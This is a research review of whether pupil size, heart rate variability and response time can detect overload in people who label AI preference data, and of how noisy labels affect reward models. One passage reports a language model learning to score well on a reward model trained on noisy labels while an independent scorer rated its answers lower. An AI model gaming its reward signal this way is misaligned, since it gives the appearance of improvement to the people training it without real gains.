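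Gaze direction affects the measurement as well. A round pupil appears as an ellipse on camera when the eye turns away. If the eye starts out facing the camera, turning 13 degrees makes the pupil look about 2.5% narrower from side to side. The text in Culemann and colleagues' study extended almost that far on either side of the centre. On a 4 mm pupil, the error would be 0.1 mm, not much less than the difference in pupil size between the easiest and hardest arithmetic problems.

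Changes in pupil size can also distort the record of where someone is looking. As the pupil widens or narrows, its centre can shift, and the tracker may record a gaze movement that never happened. Culemann and colleagues cite apparent shifts of up to 2.5 degrees, and 5 degrees in one case. Their lines of text were 1.25 degrees apart, so a shift of 2.5 degrees would move the recorded gaze by two lines. Software could then attribute a moment of difficulty to the wrong sentence. The error differs between people but is stable for each person, so calibrating the tracker to each person can correct it. The researchers did this in rounds of about two minutes, in which people looked at fixed targets while the screen switched between black and white.

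Position on the page had a strong effect on pupil size in a study with a more realistic layout. In *True or false?* (Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023), 40 people checked health claims about COVID-19, each shown with five news headlines, one above the other. Pupils were largest while people read the top headline and smaller with each row down the page. The paper suggests that people paid more attention to the top results. But people also tend to read from top to bottom, so position is hard to separate from time. At the top headline, their pupils may still have been wide from reading the claim or from the arrival of a new page. Whatever the cause, a system that ignored position would tend to find overload in introductions and miss it in conclusions.

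In the same study, Shi and colleagues tried the Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity, which is based on fluctuations in pupil size instead of the size itself. They abandoned it because it jumped when someone had looked at a headline for about 1.7 or 6.7 seconds, apparently because of the recording's length. Raters also spend different amounts of time on each visit to a paragraph, so a change in the index could reflect a longer visit rather than a harder paragraph.

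Simpler measures may hold up better. In the code-reading study by Gao and colleagues, how often people returned to a region and how long they spent reading it both agreed well with load measured from brain activity. Neither requires an accurate measurement of pupil size, but both require software to identify which part of the text a person is reading.

### Overlapping responses

The pupil reacts slowly compared with the pace of reading. In *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, people searched a display freely for targets. Their pupils began to widen when they looked at a target, peaked at 2.02% after 680 milliseconds, and returned to baseline after about two seconds. A reader covers about six words in two seconds, so the response to one word is still under way when the responses to several others begin.

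Researchers can separate such responses with deconvolution, a method that estimates the typical response to each kind of event from a recording in which the responses overlap. *No evidence for a cortical origin of pupil constriction responses* gives the underlying model as

P = e₁ ∗ r₁ + e₂ ∗ r₂ + … + e_N ∗ r_N

where P is the pupil recording and N is the number of kinds of event, such as blinks or the appearance of a picture. Each e is a list with a 1 at every moment when that kind of event happened and a 0 everywhere else. Each r is the pupil's typical response to that event. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which places a copy of the response at each event and adds the copies together.

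Suppose a surprising word widens the pupil by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02 mm at successive half-seconds. If two such words come half a second apart, the recording will show 0.02, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.02 mm. The peak is higher than for either word alone, so a researcher who averaged the recording around each word would overestimate the response. Deconvolution instead finds the single response that best reproduces the whole recording when a copy is placed at each word and the copies are added together.

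The method assumes that overlapping responses add up, and *Fixational saccade inhibition and pupil dilation during self-paced limb movement preparation* cites evidence that they approximately do. The method also needs the times of the events and many examples of each kind. It therefore suits a study of how thousands of rare words affect readers, but not a company that wants to check one label, because the answer may contain a single flaw in a place that nobody has marked.

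Slow drift in pupil size is a separate problem, and one way of removing it would also remove signs of overload. In *The pupil response to perceptual switches*, researchers subtracted a 15-second moving average of pupil size from the recording, which left only the faster changes. A reader covers about 47 words in that time. If a rater's pupils widened over the first page of an argument and then stayed wide because she could take in no more, the subtraction would remove most of the rise and the plateau, though the corrected recording might still show which words surprised her.

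### Heartbeats across several items

HRV has the opposite problem with length. A 350-word item takes about 112 seconds to read at 0.32 seconds per word, so a five-minute window covers between two and three items. If one item overloaded the rater and lowered her RMSSD from 20 to 14 ms, as the letter task did in the experiment by Delliaux and colleagues, while the others left it at 20 ms, RMSSD for the whole window would be about 18 ms. The measured drop would be 2 ms instead of 6 ms, and it would not show which item caused it.

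The shorter the texts, the more items a five-minute window covers. In GREAT, people took about 21 seconds to read each text, so five minutes would cover about seven pairs. With longer texts, a window can fit within a single pair. The story pairs in the study of psychological depth ran to about 1,000 words and would take a little over five minutes to read. With two 2,000-word reports, a company could compare several windows within the same item and see whether RMSSD fell in the second half.

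A company using both signals would have trouble finding items of a suitable length, because a text short enough for clean pupil measurements is usually too short for HRV. Longer texts involve scrolling, drift and an outdated baseline, which interfere with the pupil measurements.

Existing datasets mostly avoid long, difficult texts. GREAT's texts averaged 65 words, and He and colleagues left out mathematics and computer code so that students wouldn't struggle with unfamiliar material. De Langis and colleagues dropped the longest tenth of items from PreferRead. In the caption study by Mohamed Selim and colleagues, people judged about ten words at a time. Shi and colleagues let people open and read full news articles, but analysed pupil size only for the headlines. These choices make the recordings cleaner but exclude many of the items most likely to overload a rater.

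### Flaws that readers miss

Suppose an AI answer about renting a flat gives the notice period as 30 days when the law requires 60. A rater who spots the mistake may stop, reread the sentence and look up the rule, while one who misses it reads on and prefers the answer because it is clear and well organized. The second rater gives the worse label but has less reason to show signs of effort.

Recent research on reading supports this expectation. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication". The verb should be "is", but the plural "magazines" makes the mistake easy to miss. After each of these sentences disappeared, people said whether anything was wrong with it. Each person read 20 sentences with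 such an error and 20 similar ones without one. Another 100 sentences had ordinary comprehension questions, so that people would read normally instead of just hunting for mistakes.

Readers accepted the faulty sentences more than half the time. Their eye movements showed clear disruption when they noticed the error. When they missed it, they read only very slightly more slowly than with the correct versions, a difference the researchers could explain by how unexpected the verb was. Earlier experiments by the same group found no disruption when readers missed a repeated, omitted or swapped word.

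This is strong evidence about eye movements, because it compares the same kind of sentence when readers did and didn't notice the error. It is less direct about pupils, which the study did not measure. Lenzoni and colleagues reported wider pupils after errors that people failed to notice, but those errors were people's own button presses, and the result has other explanations. A grammatical error also differs from a false fact because readers can usually still understand the sentence.

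In *Individual Differences in Political Ideology and Disgust Sensitivity*, people's pupils widened more when spoken sentences contained grammatical errors, but listeners may have noticed most of those errors. In the visual search experiment, pupils widened when people looked at a target but stayed nearly steady when they looked at a distractor. A subtle flaw may therefore produce little pupil response in a rater who doesn't recognize it.

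A rater can also miss a flaw while trying hard and working within her limits. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, although the ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this illusion in four experiments with 914 people in total. They found that offering money for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly, and concluded that lack of motivation was not the cause.

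This also makes a bonus less useful for diagnosing bad labels. If accuracy stays low after a company offers one, the items may be beyond the rater's ability, or she may be missing errors that she would easily understand if somebody pointed them out.

### False headlines and phishing emails

If false statements were harder to process, a rater's pupils might widen even when she accepted them. Shi and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people had larger pupils while reading fake news than while reading real news. In their own study, however, pupils were larger when a headline denied a claim than when it supported the claim, and larger when the claim being checked was true.

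The paper describes this as an effect of incorrect evidence that reverses for false claims. People's pupils were larger when they read wrong headlines about true claims or right headlines about false claims. Those are the headlines that deny the claim, so this is the same result, and the two statistical tests give the same value. Whether a headline was right or wrong had no significant overall effect on pupil size. Denials may simply take more thought because many of them contain a negative, as in "wearing a mask does not disrupt oxygen intake".

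Pupil size also did not differ significantly between people who corrected a mistaken belief, kept a correct one or ended up wrong. This was a weak test of whether pupil size differs when people end up wrong, because in more than 90% of trials they kept a correct belief or moved towards one. The fact-checking display helped them by predicting whether each claim was true. In an earlier study by Mirhoseini and colleagues, which the paper cites, people's pupils widened more when they judged headlines more accurately.

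Phishing emails are another kind of fluent text with a hidden flaw. In *Eye tracking study to analyze context encoding during phishing decision making*, people decided how to handle 50 emails, some of them while also solving puzzles. The puzzles raised their NASA-TLX workload ratings. Neither load nor fatigue significantly changed how often people fell for phishing, although they became marginally more willing to respond in later trials. Larger pupils were associated with fewer responses. Some emails were legitimate, so responding wasn't always a mistake, but this association again suggests that wide pupils can accompany caution.

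The result for load also casts doubt on the assumption behind an overload flag, that higher load predicts more mistakes. Even a signal that detected added load perfectly would not have predicted who fell for these emails.

### Right and wrong advice from AI

People often accept wrong answers from AI. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading AI recommendations reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% on a professional dermatology task. In the art task, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42), so some of them may have been ignoring the AI rather than spotting its mistakes.

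Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, recorded people's eye movements and pupil size when AI advice was right and when it was wrong. In a laboratory, 54 people read factual claims with supporting evidence and decided whether each claim was true. Each person judged four claims without AI, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect advice of similar length and format. After every claim, they rated their mental load and confidence from 1 to 7.

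| Condition | Reported load | Confidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.56 | 5.22 | 78% |
| Correct advice | 3.18 | 5.93 | 77% |
| Incorrect advice | 3.38 | 5.79 | 82% |

Wrong advice raised confidence almost as much as correct advice did. People's pupils were larger without AI than with it, both while they read the evidence and while they gave their ratings. Either kind of advice may therefore have made the task feel easier, which would be worrying if it also calmed people who were about to make a mistake. The advice panel also changed the display, so light or gaze position may explain some of the pupil difference.

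Sun and colleagues describe differences between right and wrong advice mainly in eye movements. People looked around the evidence more when the advice was wrong, presumably to check the advice. The checking seems to have worked, since wrong advice did not reduce accuracy. The experiment therefore reveals little about people who accept a fluent wrong answer. If the averages apply to all the trials, people made only about 40 wrong decisions after wrong advice.

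Sun and colleagues also trained programs to predict from the eye data whether a decision was correct, and tested them on people whose data had not been used in training. Five of the seven programs were right 79% of the time, which they interpret as evidence that the eye data contain robust information about correctness. But people's decisions were correct about 79% of the time, so a program that labelled every decision correct would do just as well, with the same F1 score of 0.88.

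The ranking score is more informative, because a program can't raise it by always giving the same answer. Guessing scores 0.50, and the seven programs scored between 0.49 and 0.62. The same programs scored between 0.58 and 0.64 using only a questionnaire about people's backgrounds, experience with AI and trust in technology. Eye tracking was somewhat better at predicting how much load people reported, scoring up to 0.69. As in much of the earlier research, the signals were more closely related to how hard a task felt than to whether someone got it wrong.

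Where people look may be more useful than how wide their pupils are. In *RelEYEance*, people monitored a system while an AI suggested alarms. Their gaze patterns showed whether they checked the suggestions, which distinguished people who relied on the AI too much from those who relied on it appropriately. The method also detected over-reliance during the task in a second group of users. For a rater, the equivalent would be a record of whether she opened the cited source before accepting a claim. This record would not help if she read the source and still missed the discrepancy.

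### Programming with and without AI

One of the few experiments to record HRV while people worked with AI-written material also tested whether the body's signals relate to performance in the same way with and without AI. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues gave 60 computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen two 20-minute programming tasks. Each student did one task with ChatGPT and one without, in random order. Nobody finished a program that ran and passed the tests, so the researchers scored how much of each solution was correct.

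Only the 34 students in Bari wore a wristband that recorded HRV and skin conductance. Their RMSSD averaged 16.1 ms higher with AI, as expected if AI made the work easier, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The LF/HF ratio hardly differed (p = 0.85).

That failure is weak evidence that AI had no effect on HRV. The 95% confidence interval for the RMSSD difference is about −6 to 39 ms, which includes both no difference and a very large difference. The 6 ms drop in Delliaux and colleagues' letter task would have been far too small for this study to detect. The students were also typing, which can disturb a wrist sensor. The researchers used 60-second windows that each shared 80% of their data with the next, so the hundreds of readings per student were not independent.

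Two other signals differed between the conditions, but each in only one task. An index of mental effort from brain recordings was lower with AI during the first task, and people blinked more with AI during the second. The researchers interpret both as signs that people were less mentally engaged when working with AI. They did not analyse pupil size.

They then tested which signals distinguished high-scoring from low-scoring solutions. The table gives odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. Each ratio shows how the odds of a high score change when a measure rises by one unit, and a value of 1 means no relation.

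| Measure | Part of the task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skin conductance | Early | 1.15 (1.03–1.30) | 0.98 (0.88–1.08) |
| Size of brief rises in skin conductance | Early | 0.89 (0.80–0.99) | 0.99 (0.90–1.10) |
| RMSSD | Middle | 1.02 (0.99–1.05) | 0.99 (0.96–1.01) |
| RMSSD | End | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) |

Without AI, students with higher average skin conductance early in the task tended to do better, while those with larger brief rises tended to do worse. Both relations disappeared with AI. For RMSSD, the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant in the middle and at the end of the task, but RMSSD had no clear relation with performance in either condition alone.

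The skin conductance result needs to be replicated, because it comes from 34 students and is one of many comparisons. Moreover, near the end of the task, brief rises in skin conductance were associated with lower scores whether or not students had AI. The researchers suggest that the earlier relation disappeared because students had handed part of the mental work to ChatGPT. Their scores may also have depended more on the quality of ChatGPT's code and less on their own physical state.

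Students' own ratings were more stable. Those who thought they had performed well tended to get higher scores, and those who reported more effort tended to get lower ones. Neither pattern differed significantly between the conditions. Ratings of mental demand were unrelated to scores.

Judging two finished answers is a different task from writing a program with ChatGPT's help, so a company that wanted to use skin conductance, HRV or pupil size to check labels would have to test the signal on people judging answers. A threshold that worked for people solving problems by themselves might fail for people reading AI-written text.

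## How much would an overload flag improve the labels?

Unless overload is very common, an overload flag would probably improve the labels only slightly. Most wrong labels would come from raters who are not overloaded, and a moderately accurate flag would discard far more right labels than wrong ones. Companies can also pay a second rater to judge doubtful pairs, which requires no sensor and may correct just as many mistakes.

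### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose raters give 1,000 labels on pairs where one answer really is better. They give 100 of these labels while overloaded and get 40% of them wrong. They get 20% of the other 900 wrong. That makes 40 + 180 = 220 wrong labels, or 22%.

Suppose a flag based on pupil size and HRV catches 70% of the labels given during overload (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of the others (its specificity). It marks 250 labels, of which 70 are overloaded and 180 are not. Of these 250, 28 + 36 = 64 are wrong, or 25.6%. If the company drops all 250, 156 of the remaining 750 are wrong, or 20.8%. Even a perfect flag would only lower the error rate to 20%.

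The company has dropped 250 labels, of which 64 were wrong and 186 were right. Dropping 250 at random would have removed 55 wrong labels, so using the flag removed only nine more.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the lost labels are worth. A label with error rate e is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a perfect label. Random errors multiply the better answer's average lead by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. By this measure, a coin flip is worth nothing, and a label with a 22% error rate is worth about 0.31 of a perfect label. The table applies the same flag to other invented cases, each with 1,000 labels and a 20% error rate outside overload.

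| Given in overload | Wrong in overload | Wrong overall | Wrong among flagged | Wrong after dropping | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 20.2% | 348 | 266 |
| 10% | 40% | 22.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% | 314 | 256 |
| 10% | 50% | 23.0% | 28.4% | 21.2% | 292 | 249 |
| 30% | 40% | 26.0% | 32.0% | 22.8% | 230 | 193 |
| 30% | 50% | 29.0% | 38.0% | 24.2% | 176 | 174 |
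| 50% | 50% | 35.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 90 | 105 |

Dropping flagged labels helps only in the last case, where raters are overloaded half the time and guess whenever they are. Even then, most of the flagged labels are right, because someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time. A flag would be more useful if overload made raters choose the worse answer more often than not, for example because it was longer and sounded more confident. Extra labels from other overloaded raters would not average out this error.

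Checking flagged labels makes more sense than dropping them. Suppose the company can afford 250 extra labels. If fresh raters with a 20% error rate redo the flagged pairs, 206 of the 1,000 labels will be wrong. Without a flag, the company could pick pairs at random, buy a second label for each, and buy a third when the first two disagree. If the extra raters are wrong 22% of the time and everyone's errors are independent, 250 labels will cover about 186 pairs and leave about 202 wrong labels. Picking those pairs with the flag instead of at random would leave about 198.

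The flag therefore adds about four corrected labels per thousand in this example. Repeated labels would help less in practice because several raters may miss the same subtle flaw, but a single fresh rater would often miss it too.

### Using load to adjust the training

A gentler option is to keep every label and let the training trust some of them less. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, describe noisy labels with a simple flip model:

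P(A over B) = (1 − η) p + η (1 − p)

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers A, and η is the chance that she records the opposite choice. The researchers mostly treat η as one number for the whole dataset, but show that their theory also works if it differs between items. It could therefore depend on the rater and the moment, for example as

η = ½ / (1 + e^−(a + bL))

where a is a constant for each rater, L is her current load compared with her usual level, and b shows how strongly load affects errors. This keeps η between 0 (no flips) and ½ (a coin flip). If load had nothing to do with errors, fitting the formula to enough gold items should give a b close to zero, so a useless sensor would do little damage. Nobody appears to have fitted this version to real labels.

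The next table shows how hard one label pulls on the scores during training, where 1 is the strongest possible pull.

| Assumed η | Label contradicts a gap of 3 | Both answers have equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Even a small η greatly reduces the damage from a slip on an easy pair. But a high η also removes most of the influence of labels on close pairs. This is the main risk of using load, because raters often show high load on these pairs even when they judge them well.

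Those pairs may be the most useful ones. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) sets out the standard theory for simple reward models, in which the information in one choice is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the answers are equally good and 0.045 when the gap is 3, so other things being equal, a close pair provides more than five times as much information.

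Some developers do the opposite and discard close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* started with 673 labels that favoured one answer and used only the 291 where raters had called that answer "much better", because raters often failed to repeat their slight preferences. Keeping close calls makes sense if raters lean slightly towards the better answer, because many such labels together are informative, but labels from raters who have no real opinion and just click are worthless in any number.

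Measuring L against the load that other raters show on the same pair would reduce the risk, because a rater would then lose influence only if she found the pair harder than they did. This requires several raters per pair, which most training data does not have. The gain may also be small. By the (1 − 2e)² measure, ideal weighting of the flagged and unflagged labels in the invented example would make the whole set equivalent to 315 perfect labels instead of 314.

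### How much wrong labels harm a model

Reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error. Wang and colleagues trained small models on Anthropic's helpfulness data after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, in addition to any errors already in the data. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 20 answers from a starting model. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the pick with the starting model's usual answer. They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the result to the starting model's answer. "Corrected" training uses a loss based on the flip model.

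| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model, ordinary | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama reward model, corrected | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen reward model, corrected | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama with DPO, ordinary | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama with DPO, corrected | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

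With ordinary training, flipping a fifth of the labels made results about 2 to 8 percentage points worse. At that rate, reducing the error rate from 22% to 20.8% would improve results by less than one point, even before accounting for the loss of a quarter of the data. Changing the loss function gave a larger improvement in every row, and it requires no information about the raters.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for corrupted labels. It used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were randomly corrupted, and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when all of them were.

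The harm from noisy labels may grow when developers use the reward model to train a language model. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a language model won 74.3% of its comparisons when its reward model was trained on clean labels, and 48.7% when its reward model was trained on noisy ones. An independent scoring model also rated the noisy-label model's answers lower late in training, as that model learned to score well on a flawed reward model. A small improvement in labels could therefore matter more after long training than one would expect from the reward model's accuracy.

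These experiments mostly add errors at random. An overloaded rater who falls back on a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, makes errors that follow a pattern, which a model can learn. The results may therefore understate the harm from overload.

### Training that tolerates errors

A common correction subtracts the average effect of flipped labels. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO:

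corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(A, B) − ε × loss(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here, loss(A, B) is the ordinary loss if A is the preferred answer, loss(B, A) is the loss with the label reversed, and ε is the share of flipped labels. The developer has to know ε, and estimates differ widely. The textbook gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real data, while Wang and colleagues cite 20% to 40%. An overload sensor might help by providing an estimate of ε for each label.

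But Wang and colleagues argue that their loss doesn't need an exact error rate. They prove that it still finds the right solution if the assumed rate is too high, so a developer could set one generous upper limit for all labels. If this holds in practice, developers have much less reason to measure each rater's load.

The proof assumes that every pair has a definite better answer, which often doesn't hold for matters of taste. If 70% of careful raters prefer one answer and 30% the other, a loss that assumes a 40% flip rate will treat the minority's labels as mistakes and push the model towards complete certainty. A high limit also weakens the effect of every label, although the researchers offer a rescaled version to compensate.

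Correcting for label errors can also make results worse when there are few errors. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO beat the error-tolerant methods without added noise, and the paper's own method did better as noise increased.

Other methods use the text itself to find suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each item with others of similar meaning and leaves out items whose ratings don't fit. On three datasets with artificially flipped ratings, this reduced a reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, from 0.120 to 0.107 and from 0.089 to 0.057. Language models trained with the resulting reward scores also became somewhat safer. On one standard safety test, the score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for one model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for another.

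Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on good labels being more consistent than bad ones. It could miss overloaded raters who consistently prefer longer answers, and it could remove a careful rater who was the only one to notice a subtle flaw. A working overload sensor might help in both cases, because it would not depend on agreement between labels.

The researchers also used existing software to estimate the share of suspicious labels in public datasets. The estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%, with 39.0% for Anthropic's data. The software can't distinguish lapses from differences of taste or close calls, so these figures don't show how many labels a sensor could correct.

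### What response time can show

Response time is almost free to record, and it has a well-developed theory. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence that favours one answer or the other, with random fluctuations, until the total reaches a barrier and she decides. The better one answer is, the faster the evidence tends to build up. Sawarni and colleagues give the formulas

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−2ar)

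average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

where r is the difference in quality and a is the height of the barrier. If the times are ignored, this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

The barrier matters most for overload because it represents how cautious a person is. With the barrier at 1, a rater who gets a pair right 95% of the time takes, on average, about 60% as long to decide as she would if the two answers were equal. If impatience lowers her barrier to ½, she decides the same pair in about a third of that time and is wrong 19% of the time instead of 5%. A quick choice can therefore come from an easy pair or a careless rater.

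Most of the theory rules out this second possibility by assumption. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that response times can reveal the average preference of a varied group even if each person gives only one anonymous label, but its main result assumes that everyone has the same barrier. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes the same assumption in its proof that response times help a reward model adapt to a new type of person. Detecting overload would require a model that lets the barrier change during a shift.

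There is also little evidence from real raters. Sawarni and colleagues used a real collection of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real decisions, but these were between rewards at different times, not between texts. Raters comparing texts spend much of the recorded time reading, so developers would have to subtract an estimate of reading time that depends on the length and difficulty of the answers.

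The most relevant test, in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), had disappointing results. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four labels for each pair of AI answers. Their method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems to have been, based on response time, the rater's own statement or agreement between raters. They compared each response time only with others from the same rater, because some people are slower than others.

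Response time did not help. Agreement between raters added 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Raters' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers suspect that response time failed because raters also had to explain and classify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. The study measured the strength of preferences, not mistakes, so response time could still help to identify bad labels. But the result is a reason for caution about pupil size and HRV, because their link to a label is no more direct.

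### Other cheap checks

Gold items measure mistakes directly, but they appear too rarely to catch a brief lapse. *HREF* (2024) accepted only raters who got at least nine of ten easy pairs right. This kind of test screens out people who can't or won't do the work, but it doesn't show how those who pass will do four hours later. Raters in that study took about 180 seconds per pair, or 20 pairs an hour. If one pair in ten were a gold item, a rater would see only two an hour, and someone guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

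AI tools can help check the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling against a set that people had verified. Unaided people agreed with the verified labels 81% of the time in one comparison and 76% in another. When people guided a language model that could also retrieve similar examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. This improvement is much larger than in the invented example, though part of it may be because a similar process produced the verified labels.

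Asking raters how sure or how tired they are takes a few seconds. Raters were more likely to repeat strong preferences than slight ones, so their self-reports are somewhat informative. But overconfident raters will miss their own mistakes, and people paid by the hour have a reason not to report that they are tired.

Raters could also mark the passages they liked and disliked. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), this took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. A company would learn from the marks whether a rater had noticed a false claim, which it can't learn from her pupil size or heart rate variability.

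Mouse movements cost even less to record. They can help identify raters who skip the text of long answers, as Chang and colleagues did with gaze data, but not those who read all of it and fail to understand it. In a programming study by Laudato and colleagues, typing and mouse activity predicted bugs better than body signals from a wristband did.

### Giving the work to rested raters

A company could also use signs of fatigue to decide who labels what. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, tested this idea with simulated raters. A model repeatedly selected an item that it classified with low confidence, and a recommendation system chose one of 30 raters to label it. The simulation ran for two working days and 1,224 labels, on five datasets that included handwritten digits and wine ratings.

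The simulated raters became tired after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods, and more tired with every 20 labels after that. Each step reduced their accuracy by 2% in one version and 4% in another. Mortágua found no measurements to base these numbers on and had to assume them.

A system that used past accuracy, mood and fatigue obtained about 37% more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy, or 42% more with the larger penalty. The accuracy of models trained on these labels rose by only 2.5% and 3.7%, respectively. Adding fatigue to a system that already used past accuracy and mood produced about 16% or 24% more correct labels and improved model accuracy by 1.0% or 1.9%.

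These gains depend on how the simulation works. The recommendation system was given each rater's exact level of fatigue and its effect on accuracy, which no real sensor could measure. The comparison system probably kept assigning labels to the same few accurate people until they were exhausted. Someone who did all 408 labels in two periods would be 18 steps into fatigue and lose 36% or 72% in accuracy.

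Mortágua suggests pupil size and HRV as more precise measures for future work. But fatigue in the simulation was just a count of recent labels, so a company could get the same benefit by counting labels and sharing out the work. A sensor would be useful only if some raters were more tired than others after the same amount of work, and the sensor could detect the difference.

### A test for the sensor

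Researchers should have to show that an overload sensor has incremental validity, meaning that it improves predictions beyond what simpler measures achieve. They would need pairs with known right answers, and raters who work long enough for some to become overloaded. They would build one model that predicts wrong labels from response time, text length, time on shift, mouse movements, stated confidence and earlier results on gold items, and a second that also includes pupil size and HRV. They would then test both models on raters whose data they had not used to build them.

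The second model should then find more wrong labels than the first for the same number of checks. This should hold when comparing raters who judged the same pair, because otherwise the model might only have learned which pairs are hard.

The number of labels required is manageable. Suppose 25% of flagged labels are wrong and 20% of the others, which is close to the difference in the invented example. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

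n = 7.85 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 labels

or about 2,200 in total. If the flag marks only a quarter of the labels, the groups are unequal and the total rises to about 3,000. If the cheap measures already account for half of the variation in the sensor's signal, showing that the sensor adds something takes roughly twice as many, or 6,000. Labels from the same stretch of work resemble each other, and the signal may work better for some people than for others, so the real number could be higher.

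Fifty raters who each judged the same 120 pairs would supply 6,000 labels. At 180 to 419 seconds per pair, the labeling would take 300 to 700 hours. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour. At that rate, wages would total $4,200 to $9,800, not counting equipment, laboratory staff and preparing pairs with known answers.

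## What would it take to monitor working raters?

A chest strap can measure HRV accurately enough for raters who work at home, but the evidence that webcams can detect the pupil's response to mental effort is weak. Even a good sensor would need frequent calibration and would misread some people. In the European Union, a company that used either signal to detect stress or boredom in its raters would probably break the law.

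### Sensor errors and the size of the signal

In de Winter and colleagues' experiment, mental arithmetic widened pupils by about 0.36 to 0.50 mm. In Delliaux and colleagues' experiment, a demanding letter task lowered RMSSD by about 6 ms. The table compares these changes with errors from three validation studies. *The Pupillometric Precision of a Remote Video Eye Tracker* (Klingner, 2010) checked a desktop eye tracker against a medical pupil-measuring instrument. *EyeDentify* (2025) tested programs that estimate pupil size from webcam pictures. *An observational study of the reliability and concurrent validity* compared heart sensors worn by athletes with an ECG.

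| Instrument | Measure | Typical error | Change to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop eye tracker | Pupil dilation | 0.15 mm | 0.36–0.50 mm |
| Webcam | Pupil diameter | 0.13–0.14 mm | 0.36–0.50 mm |
| Chest strap | RMSSD | 1.9 ms | 6 ms |
| Optical sensor | RMSSD | 13.6 ms | 6 ms |

The studies calculated error in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The desktop tracker's error in measuring dilation is fairly small compared with the whole response to arithmetic, but about equal to the 0.14 mm difference between the responses to the easiest and hardest problems. Its error for a single diameter was lower, at 0.10 mm, because a dilation is the difference between two diameters and each adds error.

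A pupil-size threshold set with one eye tracker may fail with another. *A new comprehensive eye-tracking test battery concurrently evaluating the Pupil Labs glasses* compared these glasses with the EyeLink 1000, a laboratory tracker, as people looked at screens of different brightness. The average pupil responses were nearly the same, but the two trackers gave very different values for individual people.

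Cheap trackers may be good enough for research. In *Investigating the Use of Two Low Cost Eye Tracking Systems*, ten people memorized digits while looking at a black, grey or white screen. Two trackers that cost under $500 each distinguished high load from low load and detected the effect of the screen's brightness. The comparison was across many trials, so it does not show how often the trackers would classify a single trial correctly.

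Webcams are cheaper still, because most raters already have one. *PupilSense* (Shah, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) used the same recordings as *EyeDentify*, in which a webcam filmed 51 people looking at screens of various colours while an eye tracker measured their pupils. For people left out of training, the programs' estimates of pupil size were off by 3.2% to 4.3% on average, or about 0.13 to 0.17 mm for a 4 mm pupil.

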